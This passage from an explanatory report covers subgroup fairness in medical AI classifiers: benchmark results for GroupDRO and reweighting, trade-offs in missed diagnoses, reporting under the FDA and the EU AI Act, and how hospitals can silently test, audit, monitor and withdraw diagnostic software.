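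Averages over all 12 benchmark datasets, most of them non-medical, fit this pattern. Balancing the data for the last layer alone raised worst-group accuracy by 8.1 points on datasets with a shortcut and 11.9 points on those with a rare label, but did not improve it under attribute imbalance. Balancing the data for the rest of the network raised it by 1.1 points under attribute imbalance and did not improve it elsewhere. Neither method helped with attributes that were absent from training, as happens at a new hospital.

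Dividing patients by more attributes leaves fewer images in each group. Suppose a developer splits each of CheXpert's twelve groups into four age bands, and one band contains only 20 of the 506 images in the smallest group. Under reweighting, each of those 20 images would count about six times as much as before, so a few wrong labels among them could seriously harm the model. DFR's results on CheXpert may show a similar effect. It scored 75.8% when it balanced by label and 71.7% when it balanced by all twelve groups, which leaves far fewer images for retraining.

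### Choosing among trained models

Training produces many versions of a classifier, because the developer tries several settings and can stop at any point. Yang and colleagues compared rules for deciding when to stop if no attribute data are available. The table shows how many percentage points of worst-group accuracy each rule lost, averaged over many models, compared with stopping at the point that was best on the test set.

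| Validation score used to choose | CheXpert | MIMIC-CXR | MIMICNotes | CXRMultisite |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worst-class accuracy | 0.4 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 6.9 |
| Balanced accuracy | 1.3 | 2.9 | 2.3 | 6.9 |
| AUROC | 10.4 | 6.6 | 10.0 | 10.0 |
| Average accuracy | 30.9 | 5.1 | 19.9 | 8.2 |
| Calibration error | 20.3 | 12.3 | 16.2 | 8.2 |

Average accuracy is a bad guide on CheXpert because a program that calls everyone ill scores 90%, higher than ordinary training (86.9%) or GroupDRO (78.9%). A developer who keeps the version with the highest average accuracy will therefore tend to keep one that seldom predicts "No Finding", whatever the training method was meant to achieve. The loss from choosing this way varied widely between models, with a standard deviation of 25 points, so some developers would lose little.

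Worst-class accuracy is nearly free of this problem and is also measured on more patients than worst-group accuracy. CheXpert's validation set should contain about 2,200 "No Finding" images but only about 67 from the smallest group. At 75% accuracy, the 95% interval is about ±2 points for "No Finding" and ±10 for the group, so choosing a model by the group's score would depend partly on chance.

The rule fails when the classifier relies on a shortcut, since a classifier that detects only the hospital has a worst-class accuracy of 90% on CXRMultisite. The 6.9-point loss in the table understates the problem, because most of the models already had low worst-group accuracy.

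### The price per 1,000 patients

Yang and colleagues found that models with higher worst-group accuracy tended to have lower precision for the label with the lowest precision, and worse calibration. Their appendix reports precision P and F1 score F for each method, from which the consequences for patients can be derived. Since F = 2PR / (P + R), the sensitivity R for the rare label is

R = F × P / (2P − F)

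Multiplying recall (R) by the number of patients with a label gives the number of correct predictions of that label, and dividing that number by precision (P) gives the total number of times the model predicted it. The figures below, calculated this way, are approximate because the published scores are averages over three runs.

On MIMICNotes, about 95 of every 1,000 patients die.

| Per 1,000 patients | Ordinary training | GroupDRO |
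|---|---|---|
| Patients flagged | 31 | 286 |
| Flagged patients who die | 20 | 74 |
| Flagged patients who survive | 11 | 212 |
| Deaths missed | 75 | 21 |

GroupDRO raises nearly four additional false alarms for each additional death it correctly predicts. This is worthwhile if an alarm only prompts a nurse to check on the patient, but much less so if it triggers intensive treatment.

Lowering the threshold would have had almost the same effect as GroupDRO. In the earlier bell-curve example for this task, lowering it from 50% to 9.5% identified 77% of deaths and flagged 23% of survivors, while GroupDRO identified about 78% and flagged about 23%. GroupDRO ranked patients no better than ordinary training did, with an AUROC of 0.850 against 0.853.

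On CheXpert the rare label is "No Finding", which reverses the meaning of the trade. About 100 of every 1,000 images have that label.

| Per 1,000 patients | Ordinary training | GroupDRO |
|---|---|---|
| Called healthy | 146 | 280 |
| Healthy and called healthy | 55 | 79 |
| Ill and called healthy | 91 | 201 |

With GroupDRO, the share of ill patients called healthy rises from about 10% to 22% (21% if calculated from the reported average accuracies). GroupDRO correctly clears 24 more healthy people but misses 110 more ill ones. In triage, a missed illness is usually worse than a false alarm, so the classifier with the worst-group accuracy of 50.2% is the safer of the two at these thresholds. Worst-group accuracy favours the less safe classifier here because it gives both kinds of error equal weight.

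GroupDRO caused a smaller increase in missed illness on MIMIC-CXR, whose labels are more balanced. By the same calculation, models called about 21% of ill patients healthy with ordinary training and 23% with GroupDRO.

The predicted probabilities also suffer. GroupDRO raised the average calibration error from 2.1 to 22.2 percentage points on MIMICNotes and from 8.6 to 21.1 on CheXpert. Balancing the labels inflates the predicted odds of the rare one. If π is the real share of patients with that label, a developer can roughly undo this:

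corrected odds = predicted odds × π / (1 − π)

On MIMICNotes, this step changes a predicted risk of 50% to 9.5%. A hospital that skipped it and read the outputs as real risks would greatly overestimate most patients' risk.

### Why other studies found little gain

Three large comparisons found that no method reliably beats simple training. In 2022, Zhang and colleagues compared ordinary training with nine alternatives for classifying "No Finding", pneumothorax and fracture on MIMIC-CXR and CheXpert. No method significantly outperformed ordinary training on data balanced by demographic group. Balancing sometimes improved AUROC over ordinary training on the original data. GroupDRO did not significantly improve performance on the worst group, and JTT and another method that infers the groups made the classifiers worse and less well calibrated.

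Pfohl and colleagues predicted death, long hospital stays and readmission from structured hospital records, such as laboratory results and diagnosis codes, rather than images or notes. They tested five tasks across three databases, the largest with 212,140 patients. With few exceptions, GroupDRO and its variants, balancing, and separate models for each group did no better than ordinary training. The exceptions were small. In predicting deaths at Stanford, for example, balancing improved calibration for Black patients, who made up 4% of the data, and choosing settings by the worst group's AUROC raised overall AUROC by about 0.007.

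*MEDFAIR* (Zong, Yang and Hospedales, 2022) compared 11 algorithms by training more than 7,000 models on ten datasets of medical images, from chest X-rays to brain scans. None was significantly better than ordinary training, either on data from the same source as the training data or on data from elsewhere. The significance test compares the methods' average ranks across combinations of dataset and attribute. If it covered all 20 combinations, a method would have to rank about 3.4 places higher on average than ordinary training, out of 11, to count as significantly better. The result rules out a method that does best on nearly every combination, but the test could have missed a modest improvement.

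These findings conflict with the 2023 benchmark much less than the headline numbers suggest, and the main reason is the metric. All three studies relied heavily on AUROC, which a change of threshold cannot affect. The benchmark's own AUROC figures look much like theirs:

| Task | Ordinary training | GroupDRO |
|---|---|---|
| CheXpert | 0.848 | 0.860 |
| MIMIC-CXR | 0.852 | 0.837 |
| MIMICNotes | 0.853 | 0.850 |

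The results also depend on how groups are defined. The three studies grouped patients by attributes such as sex or age, without regard to the label. Balancing these groups makes men and women equally numerous but leaves "No Finding" at about a tenth of the CheXpert images, so it does not correct the label imbalance that accounts for the benchmark's largest gains on X-rays. The choice of baseline explains some of the remaining difference in results. Zhang and colleagues compared every method with training on balanced data, and in the benchmark, too, reweighting did about as well as GroupDRO on CheXpert.

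A single new threshold could not have produced the 5.5-point gain on MIMIC-CXR, because the two labels already had similar accuracies and the weakness was in a particular race-by-sex category. GroupDRO may have trained the network to detect that category and shift its scores, which works like a separate threshold for each group. That would be consistent with the lower overall AUROC. Choosing settings on the test set may also have inflated the gain.

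Pham and colleagues' study of rare findings also suggests that thresholds matter. On MIMIC-CXR, GroupDRO did no better than ordinary training once both had a threshold tuned for each finding.

Pfohl and colleagues concluded that improving predictions for a group may require more data from its patients or less noisy data. For the X-ray collections, radiologists could reduce the noise by checking labels in the smallest groups. Reviewing all 574 images labeled as pneumonia in the smallest CXRMultisite group would be a modest job, and no reweighting scheme can work well if half of them show no pneumonia.

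### Levelling down

A method can also make a classifier look fairer without helping anyone, by narrowing the gap between groups only through harm to the better-served group. This is called levelling down. Zhang and colleagues saw it on MIMIC-CXR when they strengthened the penalties for differences between groups, as described earlier.

How a developer chooses among the resulting models decides whether this happens. Take three invented classifiers and two groups, the first with 90% of the patients:

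| Classifier | First group | Second group | Average | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 70% | 88% | 20 points |
| B | 86% | 76% | 85% | 10 points |
| C | 70% | 70% | 70% | 0 points |

Model A has the highest average accuracy, C has the smallest gap between groups, and B has the highest worst-group accuracy, so each criterion selects a different model. Zong and colleagues tested two rules that avoid C. The first discards any model if another does better for at least one group and no worse for the others, then selects the remaining model with the highest worst-group score. The second finds the best score any model achieved for each group, here 90% and 76%, and selects the model whose scores are closest to these. Both rules would select B. Zong and colleagues used AUROC for each group instead of accuracy, and found that the choice of rule significantly affected fairness but the choice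 of algorithm did not.

Zhang and colleagues selected models by the worst group's AUROC. Because strong fairness penalties lowered AUROC, they kept selecting versions with weak penalties, and the fairness methods did little to close the gaps they were designed to close.

Zong and colleagues argue that equal performance makes more sense as a goal when groups compete for something scarce, such as intensive care beds. In diagnosis, missing more disease in one group does not help another. Moving from A to B does help the second group, which gains 6 points while the first loses 4. The first group is nine times as large, though, so among 1,000 patients the change adds 36 errors and removes 6. Whether that is acceptable depends on how bad the errors are and how much weight the hospital gives to the worse-off group.

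### Attribute removal, artificial images and discovered groups

Some methods are designed to stop a network from encoding the attribute. Zong and colleagues compared several and found no significant advantage, but the 2024 study of fairness across hospitals found that one of them, DANN, had the smallest gaps at new hospitals. Zong and colleagues measured AUROC, while the 2024 study measured missed diagnoses at a fixed threshold.

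Removing information about an attribute such as age from a network can harm its calibration. If younger patients are more often healthy than older ones, a network without information about age must give the same probability to a younger and an older patient whose images are otherwise alike, and that probability will be wrong for at least one of them. Bai and colleagues' method, described earlier, partly avoids this problem by comparing patients of similar age and the same sex when it removes the influence of the hospital.

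Artificial training images can also be created for rare combinations. The benchmark included a simple version of this, LISA, which blends pairs of images from the same or different groups. A blend of pneumonia images from two hospitals still shows pneumonia but has the marks of both scanners, which should make the hospital less useful as a clue. With attribute data, LISA reached a worst-group accuracy of 75.6% on CheXpert, as good as reweighting. On CXRMultisite, where blending across hospitals should help most, its worst-group accuracy was 0.0%. Image generators can produce far more realistic X-rays than blending, but a generator that learned what pneumonia looks like at one hospital from 574 images, many of them mislabelled, would reproduce those errors in the images it makes.

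Developers can also train on groups that software has discovered, as Bissoto and colleagues did in 2026 with their cluster of X-rays showing pacemakers. This doesn't require recorded attributes, but a discovered cluster may only collect patients whose outcomes are hard to predict. In the earlier example of a classifier with perfect probabilities, patients with a predicted risk of 60% have an average loss of 0.67, compared with 0.20 for those with a risk of 5%. GroupDRO would give more weight to the higher-risk cluster, although no classifier could do better on those patients with the same information. Developers should therefore make the same-score comparison described earlier before retraining on a cluster.

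## Checking a diagnostic model before and during hospital use

A hospital that buys a classifier usually cannot retrain it, but it can decide whether to use it, for which patients and at what threshold. To make those decisions, it needs error rates for its own patient groups. Manufacturers publish few such results, so the hospital has to measure most of them itself.

### What makers disclose

In the US, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorises medical software before it goes on sale. The FDA's public list of AI-enabled devices had 1,614 entries in its September 4, 2026 update, according to IntuitionLabs. The true number is probably higher, because the list includes only devices whose public summaries use AI-related terms. MedTech Dive counts a record 331 authorisations in 2025 and reports that most AI devices are for radiology. Most devices take a streamlined route for products that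 resemble one already on the market (Mesko, 2026, *The Current State Of Over 1600 FDA-Approved, AI-Based Medical Devices*).

The public summaries seldom describe the patients on whom the maker tested the device. *A scoping review of reporting gaps in FDA-approved AI medical devices* by Muralidharan, Adewale and colleagues (2024) covered 692 devices that the FDA authorised between 1995 and 2023. *Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI* cites the review as finding information on race or ethnicity for under 4% of devices, on age subgroups for under 19% and on socioeconomic factors for under 1%. *Artificial intelligence in cardiology* gives the review's figure for race or ethnicity as 3.6%, or about 25 devices. A summary can list the race of the test patients without giving the accuracy for each race, so even fewer summaries may include the results a hospital needs.

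Public reporting looks somewhat better for newer devices. *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* reports that, of 168 devices authorised in 2024, 43.5% had public data on the sex of the test patients and 15.5% on race or ethnicity. Reviewers count differently, though. Lin, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices*, found no demographic data for 95.5% of devices and no assessment of bias for 91.3%. They note that a summary may omit material the maker gave the FDA. A hospital should therefore ask the maker for results by group before concluding that none exist.

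Published studies often describe their patients' demographics but leave out how well the product performed for each group. Walston, Takita and colleagues (2026) reviewed 545 studies of 252 commercial radiology products in *The current state of demographic subgroup reporting for commercially available AI*. Of these studies, 392 gave the number of patients by sex, age or race, but only 77 also gave the product's performance for those groups, and only eight did so for race or ethnicity. Chest X-ray studies included group performance more often than most, in 24 of 79 studies. Neither newer studies nor those funded by the manufacturer were significantly more likely to report group performance.

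Walston and colleagues also calculated how badly a product could perform for a group without contradicting its published average. If S is the overall sensitivity and x is the group's share of the patients with the disease, the lowest possible sensitivity in the group is

1 − (1 − S) / x

Across 27 studies, one widely tested chest X-ray product had an average sensitivity of 84%, and women made up 47% of the patients. If women also made up 47% of the patients with disease, sensitivity for women could be as low as 66%, which would happen if the product missed no men with disease. The product could miss every case in a group with 14% of the cases, because detecting all the others would still allow an overall sensitivity of 86%. Such extremes are unlikely, but the published average does not rule them out.

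Japanese hospitals have even less information about how products perform across groups. *Scoping review of regulatory transparency in AI-based radiology software* found no approved product with results broken down by age, sex, ethnicity or hospital. Three products, 15% of those reviewed, had results by scanner manufacturer. One of them, which detects lung nodules, had a sensitivity of 65% on one make of scanner and 69% on another, and its false alarms ranged from 1.3 to 2.0 per patient.

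### Which rules ask for results by group

The FDA encourages makers to test their devices on different groups. Its main guidance on this is a January 2025 draft, *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions*. There it defines AI bias as a tendency towards systematic errors that can affect a subset of the intended patients, such as one sex, one age group or one healthcare setting. It suggests remedies that include representative data and "evaluating performance across subgroups of intended use". Such guidance is not binding, and a draft is not yet meant to be applied. The FDA put the final version on its second-tier list for fiscal 2026. *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* (Taylor, 2026) reports that AI guidance is also among the agency's priorities for fiscal 2027.

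A second document, the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), is final and covers planned updates. A maker describes in advance how it intends to change the software, and if the FDA approves the plan, the maker can make those changes without a new application. Of the 168 devices from 2024, 28 had such a plan, and 15 of those were for radiology.

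A 2024 US non-discrimination rule under Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act also applies to hospitals that receive federal health funding. From May 2025, it requires them to make reasonable efforts to identify decision-support tools that use race, sex, age or similar attributes as inputs, and to reduce the risk of discrimination from those tools. It does not require a table of error rates by group. This requirement fits image classifiers poorly because a network that receives only an X-ray does not use recorded race as an input, even if it can infer race from the image. The rule's general ban on discrimination still applies to such a tool.

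The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, comes closest to requiring results by group. It treats most AI medical devices as high-risk. Their makers must document accuracy for the specific groups of people the system is meant to be used on, and must include these results in the instructions "when appropriate". The Act as adopted applies these duties to medical devices from August 2027, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed a delay of up to a year, to August 2028. Either way, a hospital buying software in late 2026 cannot count on receiving this information.

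Regulatory authorisation is weak evidence about any one group of patients. Walston and colleagues note that an FDA clearance or a European CE mark means that a product works acceptably for its intended use, not that it is safe and unbiased for each group.

Researchers also have voluntary standards. TRIPOD+AI is a checklist of what to report about a clinical prediction model, and PROBAST+AI is a tool for judging whether a study of such a model is biased. *Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI* cites TRIPOD+AI for its emphasis on detailed subgroup analysis and PROBAST+AI for its emphasis on systematic checks for bias. A hospital can use both to decide what to ask a model's maker.

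Generative AI devices and models that academic hospitals build themselves may get separate rules. In August, the FDA (2026) asked for comments on how to regulate devices that use generative AI, including how to monitor them after sale. RAPS's *Experts favor a new regulatory framework for clinical AI models* reports that Scott Gottlieb, a former head of the FDA, wants Congress to create a new framework for the hospital-built models. He opposes both regulating them as commercial devices and leaving them unregulated.

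### Silent running

A hospital can first run the software without showing doctors its output. The software analyses every eligible X-ray, radiologists report the images as usual, and someone later compares the software's results with the radiologists' reports. The software's errors don't harm patients during this period because their care does not change.

The first problems to look for are technical, such as side views sent to software that expects front views. *A Pipeline for Automated Quality Control of Chest Radiographs* (Selby, González Solares and colleagues, 2025) presents automated tools for checking chest X-rays, tested with data from 39 centres in seven countries. Technical faults can affect one group more than others. For example, if the software rejects many bedside images, the sickest patients will often go without a result, and an accuracy table that leaves out rejected images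 will not show this.

The next step is to measure sensitivity and specificity in each group. By the earlier formula for the 95% interval, measuring a sensitivity near A to within ±d takes about

n = 1.96² × A(1 − A) / d²

patients with the disease. For a sensitivity near 80% and a margin of 5 points, n is 246, or about 250. If 2% of patients have the disease, finding 250 of them takes about 12,500 patients, and it takes that many for every group.

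Suppose a hospital X-rays 50,000 patients a year and 2% of them have a collapsed lung. The table shows the number of cases and the margin of error for a sensitivity of 80%.

| Length of silent running | All patients | A group with half the patients | A group with 8% of the patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 250 cases, ±5 points | 125 cases, ±7 | 20 cases, ±18 |
| 1 year | 1,000 cases, ±2.5 | 500 cases, ±3.5 | 80 cases, ±9 |
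| 3 years | 3,000 cases, ±1.4 | 1,500 cases, ±2 | 240 cases, ±5 |

Three months of data is enough to estimate average sensitivity but almost useless for estimating it in the small group, and few hospitals would wait three years for a better estimate. Specificity is much easier to measure. After a year the small group has about 3,900 patients without a collapsed lung, so a specificity of 90% has a margin of error of about 1 percentage point. The hospital can therefore detect a higher rate of false alarms in a group much sooner than a higher rate of missed disease.

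Comparing sensitivity between two groups takes more cases than measuring it in each. With 250 cases in each group and a sensitivity near 80%, the difference has a margin of ±7 points. For software that detects tuberculosis, Walston and colleagues calculate that measuring a sensitivity near 90% with a margin of 5 points requires 139 infected patients of each sex, and that 14 of 21 published datasets probably had too few. Even with 139 of each sex, the margin on the difference would be about 7 points. A study would need about 680 infected patients of each sex to have an 80% chance of detecting a drop from 90% in one sex to 85% in the other.

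### Finding the cases that everyone missed

Silent running also needs a reliable diagnosis for each patient to compare with the model's output. If the hospital treats the radiologists' routine reports as correct, it cannot find disease they missed. Having experts re-read all 12,500 images would solve this but cost too much.

Experts can read fewer images by re-reading only those that either the software or the original report marked as positive, plus a random sample of the rest. Suppose 1,300 of the 12,500 images are positive by one or the other. The experts confirm disease in 250 of them, and the software had flagged 200 of those, so sensitivity appears to be 80%. They also re-read 500 of the remaining 11,200 images and find two more cases. Each image in this sample represents 22.4 images, so an estimated 45 patients have disease that both the software and the radiologist missed. The estimated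 sensitivity drops to 200 out of 295, or 68%.

That estimate is very uncertain because it depends on two cases. Allowing only for chance, the number of such patients could plausibly be anywhere from about 5 to 160, which would put sensitivity anywhere from 78% down to 49%. Later CT scans, laboratory results and repeat visits can reveal some of the missed cases without more re-reading. However, patients who get a CT scan are often those a doctor was already worried about.

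### Auditing the test data

Local test data can also contain shortcuts, such as the link between chest drains and collapsed lungs described earlier, and software that relies on the same shortcut will pass the test.

A dataset audit looks for such links without testing any particular classifier. *Detecting Dataset Bias in Medical AI* (Drenkow, Pavlak and colleagues, 2025) presents one called G-AUDIT, from Johns Hopkins University and the FDA. It scores each recorded attribute on utility, which is how strongly the attribute is associated with the label, and detectability, which is how well software can infer the attribute from the image, text or other data. A likely shortcut scores high on both, because a network can only use an attribute it can detect, and using it only helps if the attribute is associated with the label.

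They tested the method on 25,331 photographs of skin lesions, labelled as malignant or benign.

| Attribute | Utility | Detectability |
|---|---|---|
| Year of the image | 0.052 | 0.862 |
| Original image height | 0.050 | 0.887 |
| Patient's age | 0.035 | 0.112 |
| Sex | 0.003 | 0.168 |
| Skin colour | 0.000 | 0.424 |

Image height can reveal which camera or clinic produced a picture, and software could infer it even after the team had resized all the images. Using an artificial attribute of similar strength, the team estimated that a classifier relying on such a shortcut could, in the worst case, lose about 0.2 of AUROC where the link between height and diagnosis no longer holds. The audit does not show that any given classifier uses the shortcut.

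Mathias Unberath, who co-wrote the paper, gave a related example, which The Jerusalem Post reported in August 2026 in *New tool detects biases in medical AI data sets*. Cancer clinics often place a ruler beside a growth to track its size, so a network can learn to treat a ruler as a sign of cancer. That clue would be missing from a picture taken at home with a phone.

The audit gave similar results for other kinds of data. In doctors' notes labelled for stigmatising language, clinical specialty had higher utility than the patient's race or sex in two of three tasks. In intensive care records from MIMIC-III, many of the most detectable attributes were missing values, such as an unrecorded temperature. Missing values can reflect the staff's judgement, much as the wording of a note does.

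Drenkow and colleagues suggest that the method would have found the chest drains automatically, though they did not test it on chest X-rays. It could find them only if someone had first recorded which images show a drain, and the public datasets mostly lack that information. A hospital could have staff record drains, bedside images and scanner model for a few hundred local cases, then audit those cases. Mount Sinai in New York has developed another audit tool, AEquity, and tested it on medical images and patient records, according to *Mount Sinai AI tool detects bias in health datasets* in Becker's Hospital Review.

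### Groups with too few cases

Five hospitals with 50 cases each from the same group can pool them to get 250. However, the pooled figure is misleading if the software performs differently across hospitals. For example, a sensitivity of 90% at four hospitals and 40% at the fifth averages 80%. With 50 cases, the fifth hospital's margin of error is about ±14 points, which is narrow enough to show a problem there. Each hospital should therefore look at its own result as well as the pooled one.

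Another option is to search old records for positive cases instead of waiting for new ones. If half the collected images show the disease, a set with 250 cases needs 500 images instead of 12,500. Sensitivity and specificity remain valid if the chosen images are typical of ill and healthy patients in that group. Precision measured on this set will be far too high, however, because precision rises with the disease rate. Old records also over-represent the cases that doctors recognised at the time.

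Sometimes a wide interval is good enough. If the software finds 36 of 40 cases in a group, the 95% interval for its sensitivity runs from about 77% to 96%. A hospital that requires sensitivity above 75% can proceed, but one that requires 85% cannot. The hospital should set the minimum before it sees the results, or it will be tempted to choose one that the software passes.

If none of this produces enough evidence, the hospital can exclude the group from the software's use. Children are the clearest case. A review led by Cincinnati Children's covered more than 200 public collections of medical images, and only 6,026 of the 512,608 images with a recorded age were of children (*Was This AI Tool Tested in Children?*, Cincinnati Children's). *Lack of children in public medical imaging data* found that chest X-ray models trained on adults raise more false alarms in younger children. Restricting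 such software to adults is simple because hospitals know their patients' ages. Excluding a racial group would be much harder to defend, because it would deny those patients any benefit and records of race are often missing or wrong. For such a group, the hospital could use the software only as an extra check after a radiologist has read the image.

### Starting to use the software

The hospital can also use data from the silent period to set a local decision threshold. As shown earlier, this can recover much of the sensitivity or specificity lost when a model moves to a new hospital. The hospital should choose the threshold on one part of the data and measure the error rates on another.

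The number of alerts matters as much as the error rates. At the hypothetical hospital, which takes about 137 X-rays a day, software with a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 90% would correctly flag about two collapsed lungs a day and raise about 13 false alarms. If radiologists find that too many, they may start to ignore the alerts. The sensitivity measured during silent testing, when radiologists couldn't see the alerts, would then overstate the benefit to patients.

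The harm from missed findings depends on how the hospital uses the software. If it reads X-rays after the radiologist, it can only add findings, though it may waste time and lead to unnecessary follow-up. If it is used for triage, a patient whose finding it misses waits longer. If it clears images it classifies as normal without human review, nobody looks at that patient's X-ray. A hospital could reasonably accept a wide interval for a group when the software is a second reader, but not when it clears images on its own.

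### Whether a doctor catches the errors

Many hospitals rely on a doctor to check the software's output. Let s be the software's sensitivity in a group and r the share of its misses that the doctor catches. The two together find

s + (1 − s) × r

of the cases. The next table uses a sensitivity of 80% in one group and 65% in another.

| Share of the software's misses that the doctor catches | First group | Second group | Gap |
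|---|---|---|---|
| 80% in both groups | 96% | 93% | 3 points |
| 50% in both groups | 90% | 82.5% | 7.5 points |
| 80% in the first, 50% in the second | 96% | 82.5% | 13.5 points |
| None | 80% | 65% | 15 points |

A careful doctor who reads every image independently removes most of the gap. The second row could describe a doctor who trusts the software and looks less closely at images it has cleared. The third row could arise if the software was trained on reports by doctors who tend to overlook the same signs in the same patients. In that case, the doctor is least likely to catch the software's errors in the patients for whom it makes the most errors.

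Review of the flagged images alone cannot help with missed disease, since it removes only false alarms.

Doctors are also unlikely to notice that the errors cluster in one group. If the second group has 80 cases a year, a sensitivity 15 points lower means 12 extra misses. Spread across ten radiologists, that is about one each per year, and a radiologist may never learn of it. A doctor's review can protect individual patients, but someone has to count the errors by group to find the pattern.

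Studies of software in use provide little evidence on how much of the gap doctors remove in practice. Lunde (2026), in *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, could link only 34 FDA-cleared AI devices to a registered prospective trial. Twelve had posted results, and only three had been tested on outcomes that matter to patients, such as death or readmission. Most of the studies were observational, with small groups of similar patients and few subgroup analyses.

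### Half a million X-rays in Central and Eastern Europe

*AI-Assisted Routine Chest X-Rays May Expand Opportunities for Lung Cancer Detection* (Cipriano, December 2026) reports one of the largest recent studies, which followed software in routine use at 41 hospitals in Poland, the Czech Republic, Hungary and Romania. Between January 2025 and August 2026, the software analysed 494,688 chest X-rays taken for any reason. Radiologists reviewed the images, an outside panel reviewed the flagged ones again, and patients with suspicious findings had CT scans, biopsies or other tests. The hospitals selected 4,288 examinations for follow-up and found 209 previously undiagnosed cancers, about one for every 20 follow-ups.

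The study shows that software, radiologists and follow-up together can find unsuspected cancers on a large scale. It had no comparison group, so it does not show how many of the 209 cancers the radiologists would have found without the software. The published figures also omit the number of cancers the software missed, which is needed to calculate its sensitivity. Daniel Kvak, who presented the study, is the chief technology officer of Carebot, a Prague software company.

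Of 189 patients with a new cancer and usable data, 45.5% were younger than 55 or older than 75, outside the ages eligible for Czech lung cancer screening. The figure covers only patients whose cancer the system found, so it can't show whether the system missed more cancers in some age groups than in others. Among newly diagnosed lung cancers, 44.1% were at stages I to III, compared with 29.3% of those already known or treated. Known cancers have had longer to spread, so the difference is weak evidence that the software leads to earlier diagnosis.

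Cipriano reports combined totals for all 41 hospitals. Separate results for each hospital would not have helped much, since the average hospital had about five of the cancers. At the rate the study found them, finding 250 cases would take about 590,000 X-rays, more than the whole study included, and comparing men and women would take that many for each sex. For rare diseases, results by group will have to come from pooled registries or collections of confirmed cases.

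### Monitoring after the start

A model that performs well at first can get worse later. In its draft guidance, the FDA warns of data drift, in which the systems that supply a device's inputs change in ways that affect its performance but aren't evident to users. For example, a hospital might start using a new scanner.

The share of patients flagged is the easiest number to monitor because it requires no diagnoses. At the invented hospital it should be 11.4%, with a margin of about 1 percentage point for a single month. If a new scanner doubled the false alarms, the hospital would notice within days. But if sensitivity fell from 80% to 60% and specificity did not change, the share flagged would drop by only 0.4 points, which is within the monthly margin, so a steady share is not evidence that the software still finds the disease.

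Monitoring sensitivity requires confirmed cases. The hospital has about 83 a month, so a 20-point fall across all patients would be fairly clear after a month or two. But the group with 8% of the patients has only 20 cases in three months. If the hospital raises an alarm whenever the software finds 13 or fewer of those 20, there is a 75% chance of an alarm that quarter when the group's sensitivity has fallen to 60%, and a 9% chance of a false alarm when it is still 80%. With eight groups of this size, at least one false alarm would occur in about half of all quarters.

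An alarm this unreliable should prompt a response that takes little effort, such as having a radiologist look through the missed cases for a common cause. For example, the missed images may all come from one bedside machine. Subgroup discovery can help with this search, although its clusters need the checks described earlier.

Each update needs its own test, even if the maker carries it out under a plan the FDA has already approved. A new version can raise average accuracy and still do worse for one group. The hospital should keep its confirmed cases and run both versions on the same images, which gives a more precise comparison than using two separate sets of patients. If the versions disagree on 10% of 250 cases, the margin of error for the difference in sensitivity is about 4 percentage points, compared with 7 for separate sets. The hospital should not give the maker these images for training,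 because the test would then no longer be independent.

### When to withdraw the software

Before a hospital starts using the software, it should decide what results would make it stop. Suppose it requires a sensitivity of at least 70% in every group, and sensitivity in a small group falls from 80% to 60%. If the hospital waits until the whole 95% confidence interval is below 70%, it will need about a year of cases, and by then the software will have missed about 16 more patients than it would have at 80% sensitivity. If it stops after the first quarter in which measured sensitivity is below 70%, it will often withdraw software that meets the requirement.

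Whether to pause the software depends on what patients would lose while it is off. If radiologists still read every image promptly, patients lose little, and a hospital can pause the software on weak evidence. If the software has replaced a human reading, staff have to take over that work during a pause, so the hospital has to keep that capacity for as long as it uses the software. If the misses come from one bedside machine, the hospital can switch the software off for that machine's images and keep using it for the rest.
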